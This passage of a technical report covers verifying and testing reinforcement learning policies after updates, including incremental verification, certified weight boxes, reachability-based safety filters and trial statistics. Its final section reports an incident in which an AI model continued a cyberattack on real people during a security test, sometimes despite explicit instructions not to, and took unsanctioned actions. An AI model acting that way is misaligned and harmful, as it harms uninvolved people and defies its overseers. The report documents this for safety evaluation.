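Ugare and colleagues also prove that the old splits are sufficient if an update changes only the last layer, and by a small enough amount. Suppose the safety score is one of the network's outputs, a negative score means a violation, and the old proof shows that the score is at least 0.5 for every input. Changing the last layer's weights by a matrix of size δ changes the score by at most δ times the largest possible size of that layer's input. If that size is 100, every update with δ up to 0.005 keeps the score at zero or above. The experiments also covered changes to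 all layers, for which the old splits are not guaranteed to be sufficient.

Most of the experiments used quantization, which rounds the weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers. On image classifiers, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast on average as verification from scratch. In the best case, verification time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a speedup of 43 times. The networks in the study closest to reinforcement learning policies were ACAS-XU, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. On these, IVAN was 9.5 times as fast with 16-bit rounding and 3.1 times as fast with 8-bit rounding.

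IVAN's speedup disappears as the update gets larger. Ugare and colleagues also randomly changed every weight in five image classifiers. A speedup below 1 means that IVAN took longer than verification from scratch.

| Random change to each weight | Speedup, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.29 to 1.97 |
| 5% | 0.57 to 1.57 |
| 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 |

When the weights changed by 10%, IVAN was slower than verifying from scratch on four of the five networks. According to Ugare and colleagues, even a 2% change to every weight alters a network more than typical fine-tuning does. Long reinforcement learning runs may change it more, so it would be sensible to run incremental and from-scratch verification at the same time and stop when either finishes.

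In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present Olive, which also reuses the old splits but first checks the parts it estimates, from the old proof, are most likely to contain a counterexample. One version always checks the most likely part next, while another sometimes tries less likely ones in case the old proof is misleading. On 1,445 problems from 15 image-classification networks, Olive was clearly faster than IVAN when a counterexample existed and about as fast when the property held. After a policy update, it should therefore detect an unsafe policy sooner.

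*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) considers reusing two other kinds of information from an old proof, abstractions and Lipschitz constants. Abstractions are simplified outer descriptions of a network or its possible states, and Lipschitz constants limit how fast the output can change as the input changes. Suppose the steering policy changes from u = −0.5x to u = −0.6x. At test points 0.1 apart, the old and new actions differ by at most 0.1. Every other position is within 0.05 of a test point, and the two policies have Lipschitz constants of 0.5 and 0.6, so the actions differ by at most 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.5 + 0.6) = 0.155 anywhere in the region. Adding this margin to the old set [−0.5, 0.5] gives [−0.655, 0.655], which is safe. The calculation needs a valid Lipschitz constant for the new network, because using the old one after a large update could produce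 a false negative.

A newer method, presented in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026), has a similar restriction. It stores combinations of ReLU cases that an earlier run has ruled out, so that later runs can skip them. The method is designed for related queries about the same network and does not cover changed weights. A combination that was impossible in the old network may be possible in the new one, so skipping it could hide a violation. The method could still speed up the check of π', which may involve thousands of queries about the new network.

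### Reusing the old reachable sets

IVAN assumes that the input region and the requirement stay the same, which is a problem when checking whole trajectories. After the first step, π' may take the system to different states than π did, so every later step may start from a different region.

One way around this is to keep the old regions and check whether π' stays within them. Suppose the old proof produced safe regions R_0, R_1, …, R_H, one for each step. If π' takes every state in R_t into R_{t+1} for each t from 0 to H−1, it is also safe for H steps. This is the continuous version of the reuse rule for finite models. Each check covers a fixed region and can run separately, so over-approximation does not build up across steps. The input regions also stay the same across updates, which suits tools such as IVAN.

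In the steering example, the old proof bounded the position within [−1, 1] at every step. A new policy u = −kx maps this region to positions at most |1 − k| from the center, so the old proof still holds for any k from 0 to 2. This range includes the update to u = −0.6x but not the updates to u = −2.2x or u = −2.6x. In general, a failed check is inconclusive, because π' may leave the old regions without reaching an unsafe state.

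### Training policies that are easier to verify

Ordinary training ignores how hard a policy will be to verify. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024), Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik include the reachable sets in the training loss. They train the policy until they can verify it for one step, then for two, and so on. At each stage, the loss penalizes any starting region whose computed reachable set overlaps the unsafe states. The algorithm also stores regions whose sets came close to the unsafe states at earlier stages and keeps training on them, so that learning to be safe at step 30 does not undo safety at step 10.

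The table compares the researchers' VSRL method with the best of six other safe training methods on each task. Each figure is the largest number of steps for which the researchers could verify every starting state in the chosen region.

| Task | VSRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 |
| Driving among moving obstacles | 50 | 13 |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 |
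| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 |
| 3D drone, fixed obstacles | 15 | 4 |

Much of the gap probably comes from how tight the bounds are, since the other policies were often safe in practice. For the 2D drone with moving obstacles, one of them avoided accidents from 99.7% of sampled starts over 50 steps, but the verifier could not prove any starting region safe for that long. Policies that are easier to verify can earn less reward, however. In lane following, VSRL earned an average reward of 214, while the best other method earned 383. On the remaining tasks, its reward was closer to the best.

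Wu and colleagues call part of their method incremental verification, but it works differently from IVAN. It divides a long horizon into stages and starts each stage from the bounds at the end of the previous one. This saves memory because the program only has to work back through the last stage when it adjusts the weights. The method does not carry a proof over from old weights to new ones, so the bounds have to be recalculated after each update. The proofs apply to a neural network model of the vehicle or drone and do not cover errors in that model.

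When one policy could not be verified from every starting state, the researchers grouped the unverified states by the kind of accident they could lead to and fine-tuned a separate copy of the policy for each group. The starting state then determines which copy controls the system for the whole run. Later updates could also take less work to verify, because retraining one copy leaves the proofs for the others valid.

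## Certifying safety before the policy is updated

Most of the methods so far check π' after training. If the check fails, the training was wasted, and an agent that keeps learning after deployment must be checked again after every update. The alternative is to prove in advance that a set of policies is safe, then keep every update inside that set. The limit that Cloete and colleagues place on the policy ratio also works in advance, but its bound weakens with each step of the horizon. Anisimov and colleagues' method, SafeAdapt, restricts the network's weights instead, and its guarantee holds for any horizon.

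### Labelling the unsafe actions

SafeAdapt starts from a function U(s, a), which equals 1 if action a in state s has any chance of leading to an unsafe state on the next step, and 0 otherwise. Engineers can often write U as a simple rule, such as treating a move towards an adjacent hole in Frozen Lake as unsafe. To write U, they need to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

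A program applies the rule to every state and lists the safety-critical ones with the safe actions in each. This list is the same for every policy, unlike one drawn from runs of π.

These labels fail on Corridor and Ledge. Neither action at Start leads directly to Pit, so Start is not safety-critical. Ledge is safety-critical, but its only action can lead to Pit, and SafeAdapt assumes that every critical state has at least one safe action. To fix this, one can first add the states where failure is unavoidable to the unsafe set, using the backward propagation that Schmalz and Jain describe. Ledge then counts as unsafe, Start becomes the only critical state, and Corridor is its only safe action. This requires a model of what can happen over many steps, whereas the original labels needed only one step. Anisimov and colleagues mention a related idea for future work, deriving the labels from a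 shield, which is a runtime filter that blocks unsafe actions.

### Why k/(k+1) is enough

The certificate concerns whether the greedy (most likely) action is safe, which is either true or false and so provides no useful gradient for training. SafeAdapt therefore uses the total probability p that the policy assigns to the safe actions in a state, which varies smoothly. If there are k safe actions and p is above k/(k+1), the greedy action is safe.

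To see why, note that the most likely safe action has at least the average probability of the safe actions, p/k. The unsafe actions share what is left, 1 − p, so none of them can exceed that. Putting p > k/(k+1) into both expressions gives

largest safe probability ≥ p/k > 1/(k+1) > 1 − p ≥ largest unsafe probability.

With one safe action the threshold is 1/2, with two it is 2/3, and with three it is 3/4. It cannot be lower without more information about the probabilities. If k safe actions and one unsafe action each have probability 1/(k+1), the safe total is exactly k/(k+1) and the unsafe action ties for most probable. SafeAdapt finds the critical state with the most safe actions and applies that state's threshold to all the other critical states.

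Anisimov and colleagues give an example of a safe policy that fails this test, in which one safe action has probability 0.25 and four unsafe ones have 0.1875 each. Below the threshold, training that only raises the total probability of the safe actions can make a policy less safe. Suppose two safe actions have probabilities 0.45 and 0.15 and the unsafe one has 0.40. If these change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the greedy action becomes unsafe.

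### A box of safe weights

The next step is to find a range for each weight such that every combination of weights within the ranges passes the test. Together, the ranges form a box centered on the old weights. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) develops this technique for classifiers, and SafeAdapt adapts it to policies.

Suppose the network has only two weights, w and v, both equal to 1 in the old policy. At Start it gives Corridor a score of 2w and Ledge a score of v, so the scores are 2 and 1. Let w vary by 0.24 and v by 0.48 in either direction. In the worst case Corridor's score is 2 × 0.76 = 1.52 and Ledge's is 1.48. Corridor's probability is still 0.51, above the threshold of 1/2, so every policy in the box greedily chooses Corridor.

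For a real network, a program does the same calculation layer by layer. It takes each critical state as a fixed input, finds the lowest and highest value each unit could have for any weights in the box, and passes these ranges to the next layer. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, this takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally. The ranges are over-approximations and widen with depth, as they do when the inputs vary, so the certified box is smaller than it could be.

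SafeAdapt searches for the largest-volume box that still passes. In the example, the search gives w half the range of v because a change in w has twice the effect on the score. The search alternates between enlarging the box and raising a penalty when the bound falls below the threshold. The search may end slightly outside the limit, so the program checks the final box separately.

A smaller box is sometimes more useful than the largest one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that their boxes were still growing after 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that best allowed a network to learn the next task appeared early. Later growth mostly gave more room to weights with little influence on the output, while the decisive weights could still barely change. They therefore save several boxes along the way. In deep networks the early layers can become almost frozen, because small changes there widen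 the ranges in every later layer.

Training on the new task can then use any algorithm, as long as the program clips the weights after each step, moving any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end of it. If a step sets w = 0.5 and v = 1.2, Ledge would win by 1.2 to 1.0, but clipping raises w to 0.76, so Corridor wins by 1.52 to 1.2. Clipping can also undo harmless changes. With w = v = 0.5, Corridor would still win, but clipping would change both values because they are outside their ranges.

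### Results on two grids

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple, where the agent collects apples and must avoid poisoned ones. They first fine-tuned each old policy until its greedy action was safe in every critical state. They then trained it on a second layout using PPO alone, PPO with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), or SafeAdapt. The table gives averages over ten training runs. Every column except the last refers to the old task.

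| Environment and method | Critical states safe | Episodes safe | Old-task reward | New-task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, unconstrained | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, unconstrained | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

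The researchers appear to have tested each policy on a single episode, so "10%" probably means one safe policy in ten. The unconstrained Frozen Lake policies may also have been closer to safe than 88% suggests. The standard four-by-four map has eight squares next to a hole, not counting the goal, and the score did not vary between runs, which fits each policy making an unsafe choice in just one of those squares. If so, that one choice was enough to make nine policies in ten fall into a hole.

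Results on larger maps show more clearly that the share of safe critical states is a poor measure of risk. In a second series of Frozen Lake maps, that share rose under EWC from 67% on a four-by-four grid to 74% on six-by-six and 79% on eight-by-eight. Meanwhile, the share of safe episodes fell from 30% to 10%, then rose slightly to 12%. A longer route passes more critical squares, and one unsafe choice ends the episode. SafeAdapt kept both figures at 100% on every grid, though its success rate on the new task fell to 88% on the largest.

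### Safe actions and reachable states

In Poisoned Apple, unconstrained training left bad choices only in states that the agent did not reach. SafeAdapt removed these choices but did not change the average reward on either task. A graph search from the tested start would presumably have shown that the unconstrained policies were safe too.

Certifying actions is stricter than certifying that unsafe states are unreachable. If the greedy action is safe in every critical state, the agent cannot move into an unsafe state, wherever it starts. The converse is false, because a policy that never reaches an unsafe state may still choose unsafe actions in critical states it never visits. The stricter requirement helps when the starting states change or the ice moves the agent to an unfamiliar square, because the proof already covers those cases. But it also constrains the network for the sake of states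 that may not matter.

Engineers could reduce this drawback with a model of the possible transitions. They could take a closed set R of the kind used as a certificate for finite models, label any action that might lead out of R as unsafe, and let the policy choose freely among the other actions. This works best when R is large, because a small R forbids many harmless actions.

### Where the certificate stops

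SafeAdapt requires a finite list of states with complete labels. If the list omits a critical state, the box does not restrict the policy there, and the result may be a false negative. As in a graph search, a change in transition probabilities is not a problem, but a new hole in the ice would make the labels wrong.

When there are too many states to list, one can test a sample and add a statistical margin, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do for classifiers. With 10,000 held-out states and 99.9% confidence, the margin for a quantity between 0 and 1 is about 0.019. A policy family that passed on every sampled state could therefore still choose unsafely in up to 1.9% of states drawn from the same distribution. This guarantee is weak given the Frozen Lake example, and an update can also change the distribution.

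The certificate guarantees safety only if the agent acts greedily. In a state with one safe action, it allows the unsafe actions a total probability of nearly one half, so an agent that samples its actions could be almost certain to choose an unsafe one at least once in ten such states. Engineers could instead require the safe actions to have a total probability of at least 1 − ε, using the same softmax temperature as the deployed agent. The risk over H steps would then be at most Hε. For a risk of 0.001 over 100 steps, ε would have to be 0.00001, which would shrink the box. PPO also samples actions during training, so the certificate does not make exploration in the original environment safe.

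The old policy must also pass the test. Even if it is safe on its own route, no box can be built around it if its greedy choice is bad in a single critical state that it never visits. Anisimov and colleagues presumably fine-tuned their old policies first for this reason.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the box contains a good policy. In Poisoned Apple, the average reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91 under SafeAdapt, so the agents stayed safe but lost about half of their earlier reward. The guarantee doesn't cover hazards in the new task. To cover them, engineers would build a second box around the new weights and keep later updates inside the intersection of the two, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do for sequences of tasks. The intersection always contains the current weights, but each new task can only narrow the ranges.

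Cao and Borrelli (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, avoid labels altogether. They run the policy, record a safety score g that must stay at or below zero, and estimate how g changes with the weights. Each update may go only as far as

g + (slope × change) + (L/2) × change² ≤ 0,

where L limits how fast the slope itself can change. For example, if g = −0.5, the slope is 2 and L is 4, the weights may move by about 0.21. If the true L is 40, the same step takes g to about 0.77, well into the unsafe range. Cao and Borrelli start from an optimistic guess for L and raise it when the data contradict it. Their proof that every policy stays safe assumes a correct L and covers only the runs they evaluate, so it is weaker than a proof over a box.

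### Safe sets that belong to the environment

Another way to prepare for updates is to calculate the states from which some policy could still stay safe. Suppose a car is driving at 20 meters per second towards an obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 meters per second every second. It needs at least 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop, and retraining the policy does not change that distance. The car can still avoid a collision if the obstacle is 50 meters away, but no policy can prevent one at 30 meters.

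Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds such boundaries in systems with continuous motion by working backwards from the unsafe states. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019) describes the result as the set of states from which some disturbance can drive the system into the unsafe set within a given time, even under the best control. The remaining states form the safe set for that time horizon.

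Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a version for discrete steps. Let h(s) be positive in unsafe states and at most zero elsewhere. The best achievable value of the worst future h satisfies

V_h*(s) = max{h(s), min_a V_h*(s')},

where s' is the state that follows action a. This is the equation of Schmalz and Jain with a margin in place of 0 and 1. If h is minus the distance to the obstacle, V_h* is −10 at 50 meters, because the car can stop with 10 meters to spare, and +10 at 30 meters.

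Replacing the minimum with the action that π takes gives V_h^π, which describes only π. The feasible set of π contains the states from which π stays safe. It is always a subset of the largest feasible set, which contains the states where V_h* is at most zero. In the Corridor and Ledge example, the largest feasible set is {Start, Corridor, Goal}. The feasible set of π is the same, but the feasible set of π' is only {Corridor, Goal}.

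The calculation needs accurate dynamics, including the limits on control and on disturbances. If rain halves the braking power, the car needs 80 meters to stop, and the old set wrongly classifies everything between 40 and 80 meters as safe. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the method, describes it as able to handle general nonlinear systems and sets of any shape, but only with a lot of computing. The usual programs store a value at each point of a grid, and *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts their practical limit at about five state variables.

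### Replacing unsafe actions at run time

Once engineers have a safe set, they can place a filter between the policy and the motors. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) distinguishes three designs. Masking offers the agent only safe actions, projection substitutes the closest safe action, and replacement substitutes any safe action, often one from a fallback controller. A replacement filter executes the proposed action if every state that could follow lies in the safe set, and otherwise executes the fallback.

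The filter keeps the agent safe through any number of policy updates, by induction. If the agent is in the safe set now, the filter allows only actions that keep it there, so it is still there at the next step. This holds however the policy chooses the action it proposes. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) states this for random policies that give positive probability only to safe actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves it for every sequence of policies that a training algorithm might produce. The same filter therefore works for all of them, provided that the transition function and the unsafe states stay the same.

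In the example, a filter would replace Ledge with Corridor whenever π' proposed it. The hitting probability would drop from 0.002 to 0, and the filter would intervene in a fifth of all runs. A filter that only blocked actions leading directly to Pit would not help here, because the agent would have no safe action left once it was on Ledge. Timing also matters for the car. If the filter acts every tenth of a second, the car covers two meters between decisions and has to start braking by 42 meters.

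Jin and colleagues warn that a filter can make the agent perform badly. The agent may oscillate at the edge of the safe set, or get stuck there and never finish its task. Their shield simulates several steps ahead with the filter included, then picks the action with the best predicted outcome. Oh and colleagues prove that a filter that intervenes only when it must does not reduce performance in the long run, as long as the agent trains and operates with the same filter. The two results are compatible, since Jin and colleagues consider a policy that learned without the filter. After an update, it would be sensible to keep the filter on during training, or π' may come to depend on actions that the filter will later block.

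Real systems also differ from their models. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac and Akametalu, 2017) presents a filter that also intervenes when new observations reduce confidence in the model. A quadrotor drone learned to fly under this filter without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a point mass. It also backed away safely when the researchers introduced a strong disturbance in flight.

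### What learned safe sets lose

Robots often have too many state variables for a grid, so researchers train networks to approximate the safe set. Yu and colleagues train a policy together with a network for V_h^π and a penalty that can vary by state. They prove that the algorithm converges to a local optimum under certain conditions. They also prove that a policy meeting all their constraints has the largest feasible set if the starting states cover that set. Their definitions assume deterministic dynamics.

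Ganai, Gong and colleagues, in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), extend the approach to random environments with RESPO, a method that learns the policy's hitting probability, φ^π(s). They also criticize using the worst future violation as a training signal. Outside the feasible set, an agent that minimizes only the worst violation may commit any number of smaller ones and never return to safety, so RESPO minimizes the discounted sum of violations in those states.

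Both V_h^π and φ^π describe the current policy, so they go out of date after an update, just as a successor map does. Only an estimate of V_h*, or of the largest feasible set, can be kept, and even that estimate is not sound. Jang and Xiao (2026) point out in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that the error of a learned value function can be positive or negative, so the function can classify dangerous states as safe without warning, especially for rare arrangements of obstacles. An exact set must be recalculated whenever an obstacle moves, so they train one network for many arrangements. To keep the errors conservative, they enlarge the claimed safe set from within, subject to the Hamilton-Jacobi inequality, and search for counterexamples during training.

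Oh and colleagues measured the effect of such errors on a simulated car in two tasks, with five training runs for each method. A filter that relied on a learned value function allowed some violations, though fewer than ordinary training or CPO. The other filter simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car came safely to a stop. It had no violations in either task, and the policies trained with it earned at least as much reward as those trained with the competing methods.

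Simulating the learned fallback means that a learning error reduces performance rather than safety. Suppose the car is traveling at 20 meters per second and its learned fallback brakes at only 4 meters per second squared. The simulated stop then takes 50 meters, so the filter intervenes 10 meters earlier than it has to, but the car still stops. A value function that wrongly put the stopping distance at 30 meters would let the car crash. The simulation must still be accurate, and Oh and colleagues tested the car in a simulator, so their results don't show whether its predictions would hold on a real road.

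In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) build the same idea into the policy. They certify a small region around an equilibrium, where a simple controller can hold the system indefinitely, and train a backup policy to reach it quickly. At each step, a final layer of the task policy simulates the backup and adjusts the action so that a safe return stays possible. The backup needs no certificate. The task network's weights can change freely because the final layer applies the same constraints to whatever action they produce. The method kept a simulated quadrotor safe in every test, although its ten state variables are too many for a grid-based method. It requires known deterministic dynamics and sufficiently frequent control.

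Anisimov and colleagues object that runtime filters may hide forgetting. The policy can lose all its safe behavior while the filter still prevents accidents, and the loss appears only when someone switches the filter off or the filter's model turns out to be wrong. Engineers can reduce this danger by recording every intervention. If the filter never intervened under π but intervenes in a fifth of runs under π', they can see the change in the log before any accident happens.

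## Testing the new policy with trials and recorded failures

Proofs and runtime filters need a model of what can happen, or at least a list of dangerous actions. Engineers who have neither a model nor a list can still run the new policy π' and count accidents. Trials work for any policy, however large the network, and include effects that a model may leave out, such as motor delays. However, they are a slow way to find rare accidents.

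### How many clean episodes are enough

Suppose π' enters an unsafe state with probability p in each episode, and the episodes are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. If the failure rate were any higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. After n clean episodes, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean episodes, or three weeks of continuous testing at a minute each. In the Corridor and Ledge example, where π' has a risk of 0.002, it takes about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

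One failure in n episodes raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. Cloete and colleagues allowed for failures this way when they estimated the risk of SPoRt's base policy. A test that accepts no failures produces many false alarms. For example, a policy that fails once in 30,000 episodes on average has a third of the failure rate that a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows, but it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in the 30,000-episode test.

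The trials must use the same start distribution and horizon as the safety claim, and the policy's weights must stay fixed throughout. It is also easy to run trials that aren't independent. For example, if engineers run 100 scenarios 300 times each, they have 30,000 episodes but only 100 different situations. If 1% of situations are dangerous, there is a 37% chance that the test includes none of them.

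The result is also weaker if engineers retrain after each failed test and try again. A policy exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time, so if 14 such policies are tested, there is about an even chance that at least one passes.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, consider a company for which one car accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would need at least 100 million miles of test driving to justify putting the car on the road, or 300 million under the 95% rule. They also trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After nearly 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 10,000 episodes would have a 91% chance of finding no falls.

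### What old episodes can contribute

Because trials are so expensive, engineers will want to reuse episodes recorded under π. A million safe runs of π show that its failure rate is below about three in a million. But in the example, none of those runs includes Ledge, so they provide no evidence about the risk of Ledge under π'.

Importance weighting tries to correct for the change of policy. It gives each old run the weight

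w = Π_t π'(a_t | s_t) / π(a_t | s_t),

which is how many times more likely the run is under π' than under π. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so the method needs no model. The estimated failure rate of π' is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the number of runs. Suppose the old policy had taken Ledge in 5% of runs. It would have fallen in 0.05% of runs, each fall would have a weight of 0.2/0.05 = 4, and the estimate would average 4 × 0.0005 = 0.002, which is correct.

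But the actual π never takes Ledge, so no old run contains a fall and the estimate is 0, which is a false negative. The data must have some chance of including everything that could contribute to a failure. Uesato and colleagues state this requirement for start conditions, and the same reasoning applies to actions.

The average weight can reveal the gap because it should be close to 1. Here every old run has a weight of 0.8, so runs that make up 20% of the new policy's behavior are missing from the data. A cautious engineer would count all the missing runs as failures and report a bound of 0.2. A common variant of the method hides the gap by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of runs.

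If π took Ledge once in a million runs, the estimate would be correct on average but useless in practice. Most sets of 10,000 runs would contain no trip to Ledge. In a set with one trip, that run would have a weight of 200,000 and would raise the average weight from 0.8 to about 21.

Old runs become less useful as episodes get longer, even when the old data include every action. Suppose π chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step, while π' chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8, so the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per step. By the usual rule of thumb, dividing the number of old runs by the average squared weight gives the number of new runs they are worth. 10,000 old runs are therefore worth about 200 new ones if episodes last 100 steps, and about four if they last 200.

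Old runs are more useful if engineers can put the system back into a recorded state, as they can in most simulators. They go through an old run and draw an action from π' at each state. While the actions match, the recorded run is a fair sample of what π' would have experienced. At the first mismatch, they restart the system from that state and let π' continue. In the example, π' chooses Ledge at Start in about 2,000 of 10,000 old runs. Engineers need to continue only those runs, and about 20 of them end in Pit, which gives the correct risk of 0.002.

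### Restarting near a recorded failure

A quicker test puts π' directly into a situation where an earlier policy had an accident. A thousand runs from Ledge produce about ten falls, while a thousand runs from Start produce about two. However, the runs from Ledge measure only how π' behaves once it is there. The full risk also depends on how often π' gets there:

0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002.

The table adds a third policy, which takes Ledge more often but crosses it more carefully. (This assumes a version of the example in which the agent can control how it crosses.)

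| Policy | Reaches Ledge | Falls once there | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| π | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| π' | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Later, more careful policy | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.0045 |

Restarting trials on Ledge would show no difference between π and π', and would make the third policy look safest when it is the most dangerous. Counting only trips to Ledge is also misleading, because if the ledge crumbles and the chance of a fall rises to 0.5, π' reaches Ledge as often as before but is fifty times as likely to fall.

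Measuring both factors can take far fewer trials than direct testing. Suppose a policy never reaches Ledge in 10,000 runs from Start and never falls in 1,000 restarts on Ledge. For 95% confidence overall, each factor's bound needs 97.5% confidence, which raises the 3 in the rule to about 3.7. The risk is then below 0.00037 × 0.0037, or about 1.4 in a million. Establishing the same bound directly would take more than two million runs without a fall. The bound covers only accidents that pass through Ledge, so a new route to Pit that bypasses Ledge would invalidate it.

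A restart also has to match the state the system would be in if π' had brought it there. A robot that approaches a ledge faster under π' than under the old policy may slip more often than it does in restarts from the old recordings. If the policy has memory, the restart has to restore that too.

Engineers also have to decide how far before the accident to restart. In the original example, the Ledge state has only one action, so every policy falls from it equally often, and restarting there doesn't test the policy. Engineers have to restart before the decision that made the accident possible.

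### Finding the decision to test

Schmalz and Jain describe a pipeline that Jain and colleagues published in 2025 for finding such decisions in learned policies. The pipeline searches for runs in which the policy reaches an unsafe state. An algorithm such as TarjanSafe then checks whether some policy could still have guaranteed safety from each state along those runs. The faults are the choices that gave up this guarantee, such as taking Ledge at Start. Engineers can use them to repair the policy.

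Deciding whether safety was still possible requires a model of the possible transitions, so this method cannot be used in a completely unknown environment. The learned policies in Schmalz and Jain's experiments were also small networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units.

Engineers could use a list of old faults as a regression test, which they would repeat after every update to see whether an old problem has returned. Since faults do not depend on the policy, engineers can check which action π' chooses in each listed state without running any episodes. In the example, π' chooses Ledge at Start with probability 0.2. Passing this test shows only that π' avoids the listed mistakes. It may make others, and a listed mistake may be in a state that π' no longer visits.

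### Using failures from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues tested how well recorded failures help find remaining ones. One of their methods, prioritized replay, runs the final agent from every start condition that caused a failure during training, beginning with the most recent. They compared it with random testing and with a network that predicts which starts are dangerous, on the humanoid and a simulated car. The table gives the median number of episodes each method needed to find a failure, across five agents per task.

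| Task | Random testing | Prioritized replay | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | No gain | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

For one of the five humanoid agents, prioritized replay found no failures, although random testing showed that the agent could still fall. In driving, fewer than 20 recorded failures came from tracks that could occur in the test, and the final agents handled all of them. Passing a replay of old failures is therefore weak evidence of safety, because an agent can learn to handle the situations in which it once failed and still fail in others.

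The predictor works better because it generalizes from old failures to similar starts. The final agent fails too rarely to provide enough training data, so Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker. Its inputs are the start condition and the stage of training. It resembles the fear model in intrinsic fear, but it chooses tests instead of shaping the agent's training. The search draws many random starts, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. For the humanoid, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

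Failures found this way do not directly give a failure rate, because the search picks difficult starts. To estimate the rate, Uesato and colleagues used importance weighting, accepting each random start with a probability based on its predicted risk and then giving less weight to the starts they had favored. They aimed for an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate, with 95% reliability. This took 15,000 episodes for the humanoid, compared with 510,000 for random testing, and 750 for the car, compared with 11,000. If the predictor gives a dangerous start a risk of exactly zero, the method never tests it, and the estimate has the same kind of gap as old data without Ledge.

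The method also helps choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. After 500,000 random test episodes, 36 versions had never failed, so these tests could not rank them. The version chosen using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

The approach assumes that the weaker agents fail in ways related to the final one, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. This is more plausible within one training run than after an update for a new task, when π' may fail where earlier agents did not. Saving versions of the policy during the update and adding their failures to the predictor's data should help. It also makes sense to use random starts for half the trials. This takes at most twice as many trials as random testing alone, and the random half still supports the 3/n bound, which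 a directed search that finds nothing does not.

### Language-model agents

The state of a language-model agent includes all the text it has read and written, along with the files and websites it can act on. Nobody can list all these states, so developers rely heavily on trials and replays.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model attempted an attack on real people who had no part in the test. The institute describes its follow-up in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

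The researchers took the recorded run to a point just before a harmful step, summarized the work so far, and had ten models continue from the summary. A simulator produced all responses from the outside world, so the models could not affect anyone. The summary had nine versions, with between 0 and 16 clarifications indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. Each model ran 25 times on each version, for a total of 225 runs per model.

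Overall, the models continued the attack, or prepared to, in 42% of runs. Mythos 5 continued in every run with all 16 clarifications, while Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never continued. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the models, including Mythos 5, often continued in situations where they said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. Testing a model therefore requires running it in the situation, not just asking about it.

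Like the falls from Ledge, these rates describe behavior after a restart and do not show how often a model would get into that situation by itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) provides some evidence of this for Mythos 5, which took unsanctioned actions of some kind in 9 of the 43 original runs. That is 21%, with an uncertainty range of about 11% to 35%. The replay provides no such figure for the newer models, which were continuing a plan that another model had begun.

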